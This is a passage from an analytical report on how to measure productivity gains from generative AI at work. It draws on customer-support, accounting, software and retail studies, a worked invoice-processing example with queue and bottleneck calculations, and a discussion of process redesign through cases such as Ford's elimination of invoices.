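The small effect is still surprising, because all of the Alibaba workers were fairly new, and new workers gained most in the earlier American study. But the Alibaba workers' chats were short and followed standard procedures, while the American workers dealt with longer and more complicated technical problems. Evidence from one support department is therefore a weak guide to another, let alone to an accounts department.

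The quality measures also disagree. Customers gave better ratings but came back with the same problem just as often, which happened after 38% of all chats. Ni and colleagues suggest this is because the assistant helped workers understand and explain things but gave them no authority to offer anything the rules didn't already allow. Both measures are useful, although customers rated only about 15% of chats.

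### The best workers did worse

Ni and colleagues also divided the workers into five equal groups by their average customer rating in the four weeks before the trial. The effects of access differed greatly between the groups.

| Rating before the trial | Time to identify the issue | Length of the chat | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −6.4% | −5.7% | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | −10.4% | Not significant | +0.19 |
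| Middle fifth | −10.9% | −2.3% | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | −7.1% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Highest fifth | −3.9% | Not significant | −0.28 |

In the top group, repeat contacts within three days also rose, by 0.9 percentage points. These workers identified problems faster but served their customers worse. They still had higher ratings than the bottom group at the end of the trial, but the gap had narrowed because their ratings fell and the bottom group's rose.

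Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how top workers handled several chats at once. When these workers used it, they spent about 27% more time away from a given chat, and in half of these absences they went to a chat that was just beginning. Their replies became 9% slower, and the share of customers who came back within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points. The researchers found little sign that top workers got worse suggestions, and these workers used suggestions in only 18% of chats, compared with 39% in the bottom group. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the increase in time away is statistically weak.

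I would be cautious about the size of the rating changes too.

Each worker had only about 33 ratings in the four weeks that determined the groups, so some landed in the bottom group through bad luck and would have improved anyway. Comparing them with similarly unlucky workers in the control group should remove this improvement, making the estimated effect smaller than the raw rise in ratings. But ratings in the bottom group with access rose by 0.80, and the estimated effect was 0.81. Part of the gain at the bottom, and of the fall in ratings at the top, may therefore be due to luck. The rise in quick repeat contacts is separate evidence that the top group did worse.

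The trial also gives some evidence of how well people check a model's work. Workers in the bottom group used 40.4% of suggestions when the assistant's diagnosis matched the category they recorded at the end of the chat, and 37.0% when it didn't. In the top group, the figures were 19.7% and 15.5%. Use was less than five percentage points lower for mismatched diagnoses in both groups, which is a reason to doubt that clerks would catch 80% of a model's errors in a quick check.

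### When people choose the tool themselves

The best-known figures for accounting come from comparing people who chose to use AI with people who didn't. Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants in November 2024 and March 2025, and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized companies. The blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) quotes their main results. Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients per week and closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner. Extensive users spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, about 3.5 hours less in a 40-hour week.

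The 55% increase is in clients seen per week, so it doesn't mean that accountants finished 55% more work. CFO Brew's *Accountants are benefitting from AI* (2025) notes no significant difference in the number of unique clients overall. An accountant might work on 15 of the same 20 clients in a given week instead of 10. The figure also seems to be self-reported, since Journal of Accountancy's *Calculating AI's impact on CPAs* lists clients seen and billable hours among the survey questions. AI users reported 21% more billable hours, so they saw roughly 28% more clients per billable hour (1.55 ÷ 1.21).

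The 7.5-day saving in closing the books looks almost too large to be credible. Accountants took an average of two weeks plus 7.6 days to close a month, so the saving would remove nearly all the time beyond the first two weeks. Closing the books also depends on when clients send their receipts and answer questions, which software for coding transactions can't do for them. The companies that adopted AI were probably already better organised.

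Comparing users with non-users inside one company can lead to a similar mistake. Suppose the six fastest clerks at the invented company, who average 10 minutes per invoice, volunteer for a tool that saves them one minute. The other six average 14 minutes and don't use it. Users now take 9 minutes and non-users 14, so the tool appears to save 36% of the time, although it saves its users only 10%.

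Choi and Xie acknowledge in their trial registration, *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), that the firms in their data had selected themselves, and they describe an experiment to address this. They planned to recruit accountants and decide by coin flip who would get AI for tasks such as categorising transactions. In a pilot, the accountants with AI were faster and more accurate. This supports the claim that AI helps with this step, but it can't confirm the 55% or the 7.5 days, because categorising transactions is only part of serving a client or closing a month's books.

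Their evidence on quality is mixed as well. AI users spread transactions over 12% more ledger accounts, which makes the books more detailed but not necessarily more correct. According to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, accountants tended to follow the AI's suggestions when the transaction was uncertain and the suggested categories diverged. More experienced accountants were more likely to step in when the AI reported low confidence.

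### Speed without quality

Experiments with set tasks make quality easier to judge, because every participant does the same work and assessors can compare the results. KIT's *The Value of GenAI in Knowledge Work* describes one such experiment, which the German university ran with the University of Ulm and a Liebherr company. Employees looked up information, summarised texts and generated ideas, some with AI and some without. AI made many of the tasks much faster, and the weaker performers gained most. The effect on quality varied by task.

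The University of Ulm's *GenAI in knowledge work* reports that AI also made the employees' results more alike. Scoring each person's work separately would not show this. If ten employees each submit a good idea but six of the ideas are nearly the same, the company has fewer distinct ideas to choose from.

The quality of work can fall when people use AI for a task that looks suitable for it but isn't. Dell'Acqua et al. (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested 758 consultants with GPT-4, a model from 2023. On 18 tasks within the model's abilities, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and produced better results. On another task, chosen because it was beyond the model's abilities, those with AI were 19% less likely to reach the right answer.

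Even a measure that counts only correct work can hide such a loss. Suppose staff take 100 hours to complete 100 cases and get 80 right. A tool then cuts the time by 25% and the chance of a right answer by 19%, so they take 75 hours and get about 65 right. Correct cases per hour rise by 8%, from 0.80 to 0.86, but wrong cases rise from 20 to about 35. Whether the company is better off depends on what a wrong case costs.

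The time saved also depends on the person's role. In the experiment reported in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), product managers saved time on the simpler design tasks, while professional designers saved time only on the most complex one, so a single average for "design work" would describe neither group well.

Experiments on people working with AI sometimes mostly measure the model. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that, in Noy and Zhang's experiment on professional writing, most participants with ChatGPT submitted its text unchanged or nearly so, and spent an average of three minutes editing. The quality scores therefore largely reflect how well that version of ChatGPT wrote, and are of little use for predicting how people would work with another model.

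### Believed and measured time

The simplest way to measure a gain is to ask people how much time they save, but they may report saving time when AI slowed them down. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced software developers working on open-source projects they knew well. It randomly assigned each of 246 real tasks to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

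The slowdown applies to a small group of experts using early-2025 tools on code they already understood. The more lasting lesson is that these skilled people misjudged how the tools affected their own speed, even shortly after doing the work. The time may have seemed shorter because writing instructions and waiting for an answer takes less effort than writing code.

METR began a second round in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, though both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR thought these estimates probably underestimated the time saved, because some developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason.

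Holding back tasks in this way hides the largest savings. Suppose a model saves 5 minutes on 30% of invoices and 1 minute on the rest, for an average of 2.2 minutes. If clerks keep that 30% out of a trial because they won't do those invoices by hand, the measured saving will be only 1 minute. Volunteers can therefore bias a result in either direction, and a company that wants a fair comparison should run it before staff depend on the tool.

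Survey estimates of the time AI saves vary widely. In Denmark, users of AI chatbots in eleven occupations reported saving an average of about 2.8% of their working hours in 2024, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week, according to *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025). TechRadar's *AI tools are proving to be a massive help for financial firms* reports savings of 19 hours a week per employee, with tasks completed about 31% faster and AI in use for around three hours a day. The TechRadar figures are inconsistent. If "31% faster" means 31% less time, saving 19 hours a week requires tasks that would have taken 61 hours without AI. At that rate, using AI for three hours a day, or 15 hours a week, would save about 7 hours.

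People also seem more confident about speed than about quality. In *The Illusion of Relief* (2026), a survey of 44 people in software organisations, 72.7% reported a moderately or very positive effect on productivity, but only 40.9% did so for software quality. Almost two thirds had encountered invented facts in the output. Such surveys are useful for learning where a tool annoys people or which steps they use it for, but a company shouldn't multiply the hours people say they saved by a wage and book the result as a saving.

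### What the average gain means

In a meta-analysis of early studies, Coupé and Wu estimated the average productivity gain at 17%. This is a sensible first guess for a process one knows nothing about, but it combines quite different quantities.

Gains are hard to compare across studies because researchers express them in different ways. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* reports that law students using GPT-4 took 22% less time on realistic legal writing tasks. This is equivalent to doing 28% more work per hour (1 ÷ 0.78), so the same result can appear as either number. Other researchers count completed tasks or resolved issues, and some studies measure the effect of having access to AI while others measure the effect of using it.

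The estimates also differ in precision. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three randomised trials, at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, with 4,867 software developers. Those who had an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. Meta-analyses usually give noisier estimates less weight, so a study with a standard error one third as large would count about nine times as much.

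Laboratory experiments tend to find larger gains than observational studies. In a laboratory, the researcher usually picks a task that suits the model, tells people to use it, and stops timing them when they submit the result. At work, people use the tool on some cases and forget it on others, and much of their work is beyond its help. In observational studies, people also choose whether to use the tool, which can bias the estimate in either direction. At Alibaba, the weaker workers used it more, which would make it look less effective than it was, while the accounting firms that adopted AI may have been stronger to begin with.

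Most of the underlying studies also used models that are now old. Alibaba's trial took place in January and February 2024, but the current version of the paper dates from November 2026. Between those dates, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold. A current model might produce a larger gain than the 17%, especially where the older one often made mistakes. It would help less where support workers lack the authority to act on a better diagnosis, for example by approving a refund.

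### What to record before and after a rollout

A company can avoid most of these errors if it starts keeping records before the rollout. Two or three months of earlier data would let the invented company see how much its figures normally vary, including at month-end. It should then keep the same records after the rollout, for staff with and without the model.

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
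| Who has access, and on which invoices they use the model | Separating the effect of access from the effect of use |
| Staff minutes at each step, including instructing, checking and redoing | Replacing people's estimates with measured time |
| Arrival and payment dates, and invoices paid per month | Seeing whether a faster step leads to more finished work |
| Errors in a random sample of paid invoices | Detecting a loss of quality |
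| Supplier complaints, corrections and duplicate payments in the following 60 days | Catching problems that the first check missed |
| Each clerk's experience and earlier results | Finding groups that gain or lose |
| The model's version, its instructions and the date of every change | Knowing which system produced the result |

Software logs can show when a clerk opened and closed an invoice, but these times can overstate the work. An invoice left open over lunch looks like an hour's work, and if clerks switch between open invoices, adding up the time each one was open will count some minutes twice. The company can check the logs by observing a small sample of the work or by comparing the total with paid hours. Whoever checks the invoices for errors shouldn't know which ones the model handled, since that could affect how hard they look.

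Detecting a change in the error rate usually takes a much larger sample than detecting a change in the time spent on each task. Suppose 2% of invoices contain a mistake before the rollout and 3% afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, the company would need to examine about 3,800 invoices from each period. At five minutes per invoice, this would take more than 600 hours. A smaller company might closely examine only large payments and rely on complaints and corrections for the rest, though it would then notice some problems late.

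The comparison should also continue after the rollout, because the model will change. The company could keep a random 5% of invoices, 500 a month, on the old route. After one month, the standard error of the estimated saving would be about 0.7 minutes per invoice, which is too large for most purposes. After six months it would fall to about 0.3, the same as in one month with half of all invoices on each route. If the model saves two minutes per invoice, keeping 500 on the old route would take about 17 extra staff hours a month.

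## Following a faster step through to finished output

A model that saves several minutes on each invoice doesn't necessarily help the company pay more invoices. The invoices may reach the next step sooner and wait there, or the clerks may spend the saved time on something else. Pass-through is the percentage rise in finished output divided by the percentage rise in output at the faster step. Studies of software companies suggest that it can be well below half, while experiments in online retail show gains in sales.

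### Why the company still pays 10,000 invoices

In the hypothetical company, when a model reads and matches invoices, with one check at the end, staff time on those two steps falls from 7 minutes to 1.68 per invoice, which frees about 886 hours a month. If the clerks kept their old hours, they could read and match more than 41,000 invoices a month.

The company still pays 10,000 invoices, most obviously because only 10,000 arrive and the accounts department can't increase that number. Unless the department has a backlog, it can benefit from faster processing only by spending less, paying sooner or making fewer mistakes.

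More invoices would make little difference, because the staff who resolve mismatches are already fully occupied. Suppose one invoice in five has a mismatch that takes 15 minutes to resolve, so the average over all invoices is 3 minutes. Three specialists with 500 hours a month between them can resolve 2,000 mismatches, the number that 10,000 invoices produce. If the company bought a smaller firm and 11,000 invoices arrived each month, 200 mismatches would be left over every month, however fast the model read. This growing backlog would be only partly visible in the monthly total, because invoices without a mismatch bypass the specialists and the company would still pay 10,800.

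Faster early steps can even reduce output if they pass on more errors. If clerks catch only 80% of the model's errors in the final check, 195 wrong invoices in every 10,000 get through. Suppose these all go to the specialists on top of the usual mismatches, and each takes 15 minutes to resolve. The specialists then receive 2,195 cases a month but can still resolve only 2,000, so the company finishes 9,805 invoices instead of 10,000.

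With less rework, reading and matching takes 1.55 minutes, and the apparent saving from timing only those two steps rises to 909 hours. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calls this the "stopwatch view" of saved time. The alternative "ledger view" compares the whole workflow with and without the tool, up to the point where someone uses the result. On that view the saving is 860 hours, because about 49 of the 909 hours have only moved from the clerks to the specialists. Even the ledger view understates the problem if it treats all hours alike. The specialists are the only people with no time to spare, so their extra 49 hours of work delay 195 payments.

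### More code, but not clearly more software

Software companies record almost every step of their work, so they offer some of the best evidence on bottlenecks. A developer saves changes in small increments, called *commits*, and then submits a set of them for review as a *pull request*. Once the code passes review, the company can put it into use.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed this sequence at 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026. They used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. The data cover about 300 million events, including code changes, task records and calendar entries. Because companies adopted AI coding tools at different times, they could treat the adoptions as a staggered rollout. They studied assistants and agents separately.

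| Measure | Effect of adopting assistants | Effect of adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Tasks and projects finished | No significant change | No significant change |

A task counted as finished only when its code was in use. For agents, the estimates rule out a rise in finished work of more than 12%, while lines of code rose 30%. In percentage terms, finished work therefore rose at most about 40% as much as code, and it may not have risen at all. These are averages over whole companies, including developers who ignored the tools, so the effect on those who used them was probably larger. But the averaging affects both measures, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

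The extra code was delayed in review. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. Longer reviews multiply the effect of the added volume. If a team submits 23% more pull requests and each takes, say, 10% longer to review, its reviewers have about 35% more work. Chen and Stratton's theoretical model includes both effects by letting AI increase the amount of code and change its quality.

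Finished tasks might also have become larger, in which case counting them would miss a gain. To check, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time. Larger tasks are therefore an unlikely explanation, though the method can't show whether the software became more useful.

Companies may also have produced the same amount with fewer people. The researchers found no significant change in employment. For agents, they could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but for engineers they could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%. The data therefore can't exclude a 10% fall in engineers with unchanged output, which would raise output per engineer by 11%.

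The comparison also assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed alike. Chen and Stratton plausibly argue that the timing of adoption depended largely on how long security reviews, legal approval and pilots took. But a company with an unusually full schedule of projects might have sped up its purchase.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar pattern in different data, covering more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. According to Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, tools that complete code as the developer types raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the rise to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%. The researchers didn't calculate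 an effect on releases for agents working alone, which can't release software directly, so 140% is probably the fairer figure to compare with the 30% rise in releases, giving a pass-through of about 21%.

The process extends beyond release to people using the software. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose, but total use didn't. Some of these apps may gain users later, but so far many of the additional apps seem to have had little value to anyone except perhaps their developers.

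The same paper estimates the *elasticity of substitution* between AI and human effort at 0.25. This measures how easily one can replace the other. At 0.25, if AI becomes 10% cheaper relative to human effort, companies use only about 2.5% more AI per unit of human effort. A standard production formula shows what such a low number implies. If AI work *A* and human work *H* have equal weight and both start at 1, then:

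output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the AI work raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%. Further increases add almost nothing unless people also do more. The equal weights are only for illustration, but an elasticity this low would limit the gain from AI work alone under any weights. The elasticity describes how companies worked during the study, and it could rise if models took over some of the human steps.

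### When a gain does reach the customer

Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, studied seven uses of generative AI at a large international shopping platform and found clear gains in several. The platform ran randomised experiments between September 2023 and June 2024, leaving prices and the rest of each workflow unchanged. For five of the seven uses, the researchers had detailed data on revenue from customers or, in one case, products.

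| Use of generative AI | What the control group had | Effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | A notice that no help was available | +16.3% |
| Interpreting searches in Arabic, Japanese and Polish | Basic translation | +2.9% |
| Writing product descriptions | Human-written text, or none | +2.1% |
| Writing push messages | Standard messages written by staff | +1.6%, not significant |
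| Rewriting titles for Google ads | Sellers' own titles | −4.5%, not significant |

The chatbot estimate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 28%, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Customers were more likely to buy something, and those who bought spent about as much as before. They also didn't return more products or give worse ratings in any of the four experiments with such data, which suggests that the AI text hadn't simply led them to make bad purchases.

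The 16.3% sales gain seems to come mostly from customers getting an answer at all. The platform had reserved its limited human agents for problems after a sale, so people with a question before buying had received an automatic refusal. In a further comparison, the chatbot performed about as well as human agents. When it could pass difficult questions to a person, sales were 25% higher than with no help and 11.5% higher than with human agents alone, though the evidence for the 11.5% difference is statistically weaker.

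Adding AI text to product descriptions raised sales by 6.5% where the original English description had fewer than 50 words, but had no significant effect where it was longer. In the ad experiment, the platform's staff hadn't adapted the model to advertising, and the AI titles tended to omit words that shoppers search for. Ads with those titles got fewer views and clicks.

Lack of staff also seems to explain the result of one of the two experiments for which only the platform's own analysis was available. Sellers did not respond to more than half of *chargebacks*, in which a buyer disputes a payment. A few outsourced workers then handled most of the unanswered ones with templates. When an AI agent replaced these workers, the success rate in contesting chargebacks rose by 15%. In the other experiment, live translation raised customer satisfaction by 5.2%. The platform reported no measure of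 statistical uncertainty for either result.

The difference from software probably also depends on who acts next. A customer can buy as soon as a chatbot answers their question, whereas a developer's code has to wait for a colleague. The platform could presumably ship a few more orders without hiring anyone. At the invoice company, the closest equivalent would be a model that answered supplier queries nobody had time for, since those answers could release payments stuck in the queue.

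Fang and colleagues estimate that the four uses with positive effects would bring in $4.63 to $5.18 more per customer a year, but this estimate is fragile.

The calculation assumes that a typical customer asks the chatbot a question every two months, and that gains from different uses add up. Except for the chatbot test, each experiment's data cover 12 days or less, so some of the extra sales may be purchases that customers would have made later anyway. The figure is revenue, before subtracting the cost of the goods or the models.

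### What people do with the time they save

When output doesn't rise, the saved time goes to something else. In a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, Dillon and colleagues found that workers spent less time on e-mail, and also tracked other changes. Later versions of their paper cover 7,137 workers at 66 companies. The estimated saving depends on who counts as a user. Those who used the assistant in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours of e-mail a week. The latest summary gives a saving of two hours for everyone who used it in the second half of the trial, which was 80% of those with access.

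Workers with the assistant also worked less outside regular hours, so some of the time they saved became free time. The researchers detected no change in the amount or mix of work people did. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier report on the same experiment, found that workers with access started 4.6% more Word documents, but in the later analysis the increase in documents written was small and not statistically significant. The data didn't include the content of anyone's work, so better e-mails or documents would not have shown up.

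Time in meetings didn't change either, although workers used the assistant more often in meetings than anywhere else. A worker can answer e-mail faster alone, but shortening a meeting requires the other participants to agree. The median worker in the trial had only one close colleague with the assistant, so the trial is weak evidence about what happens when a whole team has it.

Some studies do find more activity. Collab365 Spaces' *Study of millions of Copilot Chat sessions shows how people really use workplace AI* summarises a Microsoft Research analysis of people who used Copilot more than 100 times in 20 weeks, or about once per working day. Relative to a comparison group, their actions rose by 21.2% in programs for producing documents and other work, and by 7.1% in communication programs. But more actions don't necessarily mean more output, since someone who makes ten corrections to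 a poor AI draft may record more actions than someone who writes a good paragraph unaided. Heavy users also chose to use Copilot that often, perhaps because they had more to do in those months.

Counting what the model produces has the same weakness. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI of its agent Codex, reports that the median employee in a legal role at the company generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. For the median researcher, the increase was more than fiftyfold. These figures show how much work people now hand to agents, not how much they complete, and some of that work will need checking.

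Surveys give some idea of where the saved time goes across whole economies. *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (Merola, Ernst and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review for the UN's International Labour Organization, includes a representative survey of 5,512 Korean workers. Those who used generative AI reported saving 3.8% of their active working time, at most an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Workers who reported saving more time were not much more likely to report producing more. Workers spent 1.3 percentage points more of their time on leisure at work, or about half an hour a week, and moved other time to tasks that AI didn't affect.

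Longer breaks may make a tiring job more bearable or reduce mistakes, but a company can't count the same half hour as both a rest for its staff and a reduction in its costs. The Korean figures are also self-reported, and people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them.

Small savings spread over many people are particularly hard for a company to use, because it can't easily reassign someone for the 20 minutes a day that faster e-mail has freed. The invoice company can use its 886 hours more easily, because they come from just two steps and equal the work of more than five full-time clerks. At $40 an hour, they are worth about $35,000 a month before the cost of the model, but only if the company pays for fewer hours or gives the clerks other useful work.

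### Finding the new bottleneck

A company can usually find a bottleneck by recording when each case enters and leaves each step. A queue grows whenever more cases arrive at a step than leave it. In the invoice example, where the model's undetected errors go to the specialists, the records would look like this:

| Measure | Before the model | Sixth month with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Staff minutes to read and match an invoice | 7 | 1.55 |
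| Cases sent to the specialists that month | 2,000 | 2,195 |
| Cases the specialists resolved that month | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Cases waiting at the end of the month | 0 | 1,170 |
| Expected wait for a new case | None | About 18 days |
| Invoices finished that month | 10,000 | 9,805 |

The expected wait is the number of cases waiting divided by the number resolved per month, here 1,170 ÷ 2,000 = 0.585 months, or about 18 days. Finished output is only 2% lower, which a manager could easily mistake for normal variation, but the wait is hard to miss, especially for the suppliers.

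Waiting times can also rise well before output falls. If cases arrive at random and the time each one takes varies widely, a standard formula for a single specialist is:

average wait = average time per case × share of time busy ÷ (1 − share of time busy)

With 15-minute cases, the average wait is 1 hour when the specialist is busy 80% of the time, 2¼ hours at 90% and 12¼ hours at 98%. If the model's errors add 9.75% more cases for a specialist who is busy 80% of the time, the average wait rises from 60 minutes to about 108, although the specialist still finishes everything. For the same reason, three specialists with exactly enough hours for their work would fall behind after any run of difficult invoices.

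Software companies show similar signs. The technology publisher O'Reilly describes data from 28 million automated runs that build and test code. Activity rose sharply on *branches*, the separate copies where developers prepare changes, but stayed flat or fell on the main version that companies release. A growing gap between work started and work finished is a warning sign, even if nobody has measured the queue between them.

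Measuring rework helps to distinguish two causes of a longer queue. If the specialists receive more cases, but each takes as long as before and few come back, the earlier steps may be sending them more work. If more cases come back or each takes longer, the earlier steps are probably producing lower-quality work. The company should also record the total number of invoices received, since a busy season would lengthen the queue even if the model had no effect.

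Randomly assigning invoices to the model can miss a bottleneck. Invoices from both routes join the same specialists' queue, so if the model's errors lengthen it, invoices that clerks read by hand wait longer too. The comparison might then show no difference in waiting time even though the model has delayed all the invoices. Comparing offices that use the model with offices that don't avoids this if each office has its own specialists. Fang and colleagues considered a related problem, that changes in demand from customers with AI might affect customers without it. They thought the effect would be small because buyers in the AI groups made up less than 3% of the platform's active shoppers, but that reasoning wouldn't apply to a full rollout.

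If the records leave any doubt, the company can temporarily add hours at the suspected step. Twenty extra hours from a specialist should clear 80 waiting mismatches and raise the number of finished invoices by about 80. If it doesn't, the invoices are probably now waiting for approval.

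## Redesigning the process instead of speeding up its steps

The hypothetical company could shorten its queue of mismatched invoices with extra specialist hours. It could also find out why one invoice in five doesn't match its order, and change how it buys goods so that fewer mismatches occur. This second approach is process redesign. The idea is much older than generative AI, and its best-known example comes from an accounts payable department.

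### How Ford got rid of the invoice

*Reengineering Work* (Hammer, 1990) reports that in the 1980s the carmaker Ford had more than 500 people in accounts payable in North America. Its managers expected new computer systems to cut that number by about 20%. Then they looked at Mazda, which had five people in accounts payable. Even after allowing for Mazda's smaller size, they concluded that Ford's department was five times too big.

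Ford's clerks compared 14 data items across the order, the receipt and the invoice, and spent most of their time on cases where these disagreed. Ford changed the process rather than helping them investigate faster. Buyers entered each order in a shared database, and the clerk at the loading dock looked up each delivery there. If the goods corresponded to an open order, the clerk accepted them, and the computer matched three data items and prepared the cheque. If they didn't, the clerk sent them back. Ford also asked its suppliers to stop sending invoices. It needed 75% fewer people where it introduced the new process.

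In Hammer's account, Ford replaced an unwritten rule, "We pay when we receive the invoice", with "We pay when we receive the goods". Accounts payable couldn't have done this alone, because the change depended on purchasing and receiving. A company that gives its accounts department a language model and asks for savings will probably get faster invoice reading, whereas Ford's new process eliminated invoices.

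Redesign can also remove waiting, which faster work barely affects. Hammer mentions an insurer where an application spent 22 days in process but received only 17 minutes of work. A tool that halved the work would have saved the customer less than nine minutes. Another insurer, Mutual Benefit Life, used to pass each application through as many as 30 steps and 19 people. It then gave each application to one "case manager" with supporting software, and the usual turnaround fell from 5–25 days to 2–5 days.

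The people who collected these success stories had a commercial interest in them. Hammer ran a consulting firm, and according to strategy+business, the consultancy Index built a new practice on a data bank of such anecdotes. Ford wasn't unique, since a later case study, *How Mobil shed the paper‐work hassle*, reports that Mobil Oil Australia also largely eliminated invoices. But nobody counted the companies that tried this and failed, and Hammer himself called reengineering an all-or-nothing proposition with an uncertain result.

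### Five kinds of change

Researchers have since compiled a standard catalogue of 29 redesign *heuristics*, rules of thumb that pair a situation with a change. They judge each change by its effect on time, cost, quality and flexibility, since a gain in one often comes at the expense of another. Five common kinds of change would affect the invoice process as follows:

| Change | Example | Risk |
|---|---|---|
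| Eliminate a step | Stop approving invoices that agree with an approved order | Nobody notices a bad order before the money leaves |
| Combine steps | Let one person handle a mismatch from start to finish | The same person investigates and approves a payment |
| Reorder steps | Look for a valid order number before reading anything else | A harmless typing error delays a supplier's payment |
| Run steps in parallel | Ask for approval while a specialist resolves the mismatch | The manager has to approve again if the amount changes |
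| Route by difficulty | Pay clean invoices directly and send the rest to people | Nobody looks at a wrong invoice that appears clean |

Reordering steps saves time when a quick check can end a case early. Suppose 8% of invoices lack a valid order number and must go back to the supplier, and a clerk can spot this in 12 seconds (0.2 minutes). Checking after the usual 7 minutes of reading and matching takes 7.2 minutes per invoice. Checking first takes an average of 0.2 + 0.92 × 7, or 6.64 minutes. If there are several such checks, the company should start with the one that has the highest chance of ending the case per minute of work.

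Running steps in parallel reduces elapsed time but not staff time. If approval takes two days and resolving a mismatch takes three, doing them at the same time cuts the wait from five days to three. If half of the 2,000 monthly mismatches then need a second approval, managers spend an extra 17 hours a month.

### Redesigning the invoice process

The company could prevent some mismatches by having its buyers order from agreed price lists and record any change before delivery. Suppose this adds half a minute of ordering work per invoice and halves the number of mismatches.

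It could also stop having people check every invoice. The model reads the invoice, and ordinary software compares the result with the order and the receipt. If every line agrees, the supplier's bank details haven't changed and the amount is below a limit, the software posts and pays the invoice. Suppose 60% of invoices, or 6,000 a month, qualify. Clerks check the other 40% and process 300 of the 6,000 by hand as an audit.

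| Process | Staff minutes per invoice | Staff hours per month | Mismatches per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original process | 12.00 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Better ordering, no model | 11.00 | 1,833 | 1,000 |
| Model reads and matches, with one check | 6.68 | 1,113 | 2,000 |
| Model and better ordering | 5.68 | 947 | 1,000 |
| Model, better ordering and direct payment of clean invoices | 4.09 | 682 | 1,000 |

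The 4.09 minutes consist of 0.50 for ordering, 1.50 for mismatches, 0.40 for checks, 0.68 for redoing the model's failures, 0.80 for approving and posting, and 0.21 for the audit. This assumes that clerks still check every invoice on which the model makes an error.

Better ordering, which doesn't need AI, saves only one minute per invoice, but it relieves the bottleneck. In the earlier example, where undetected model errors left 1,170 cases in the specialists' queue, the specialists would receive about 1,195 new cases a month instead of 2,195 and could clear the queue in about six weeks.

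Direct payment relies on the comparison to catch the model's reading errors. If the model reads $1,840 as $1,340, the amount won't match the order, so the software holds the invoice for a clerk. It is better to leave the comparison to ordinary software, because a model doing both jobs might disregard the difference. However, the comparison can't catch a mistake in the order itself.

### What the removed steps were for

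Companies use approvals partly to deter fraud. Nobody can count the frauds that staff never attempted, so an approval that managers almost always give can look like waste in a time study. Companies also deter fraud through *segregation of duties*, in which different people order, receive and pay so that nobody can steal alone.

Several of the changes weaken these controls. A process like Ford's removes the supplier's invoice, the only one of the three records that comes from outside the company. Anyone able to create an order and record a receipt could then pay a supplier that doesn't exist. Having one person handle a whole case, as Mutual Benefit Life did, removes handovers but can also give that person incompatible duties. If there is a payment limit, people may split a $9,000 bill into two smaller ones to stay under it.

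The audit can easily miss a low error rate. If 12 of the 6,000 clean invoices are wrong, a sample of 300 has only a 46% chance of including any of them. When the sample contains no errors, the true rate could be as high as about 1%, or 60 wrong invoices a month. Six months of samples without an error would lower that limit to about 10 a month. The company could learn more from the same hours by sampling large payments and new suppliers more heavily.

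Reserving people for exceptions also changes their jobs. Clerks will take longer per invoice because they see only the difficult ones, so a manager who judges them by invoices per hour will think they have become slower. New clerks lose the easy invoices they used to learn on, though the company could have them do some of the audit.

### Factories and electric motors

Economists often compare AI with the electric motor, a comparison the economic historian Paul David first made for computers. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* repeats a figure from David's 1990 article: electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories in 1900, about two decades after the invention of the light bulb.

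*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains why even factories with electric motors often changed little. Older factories carried power from a water wheel or steam engine to the machines through heavy shafts and belts. Many owners first adopted *group drive*, in which each motor turned a section of shaft for several machines. They could add the motors to their existing equipment and keep the old layout. With *unit drive*, each machine had its own motor, so owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work, on one floor of a lighter building. They could also alter one department without shutting down the others.

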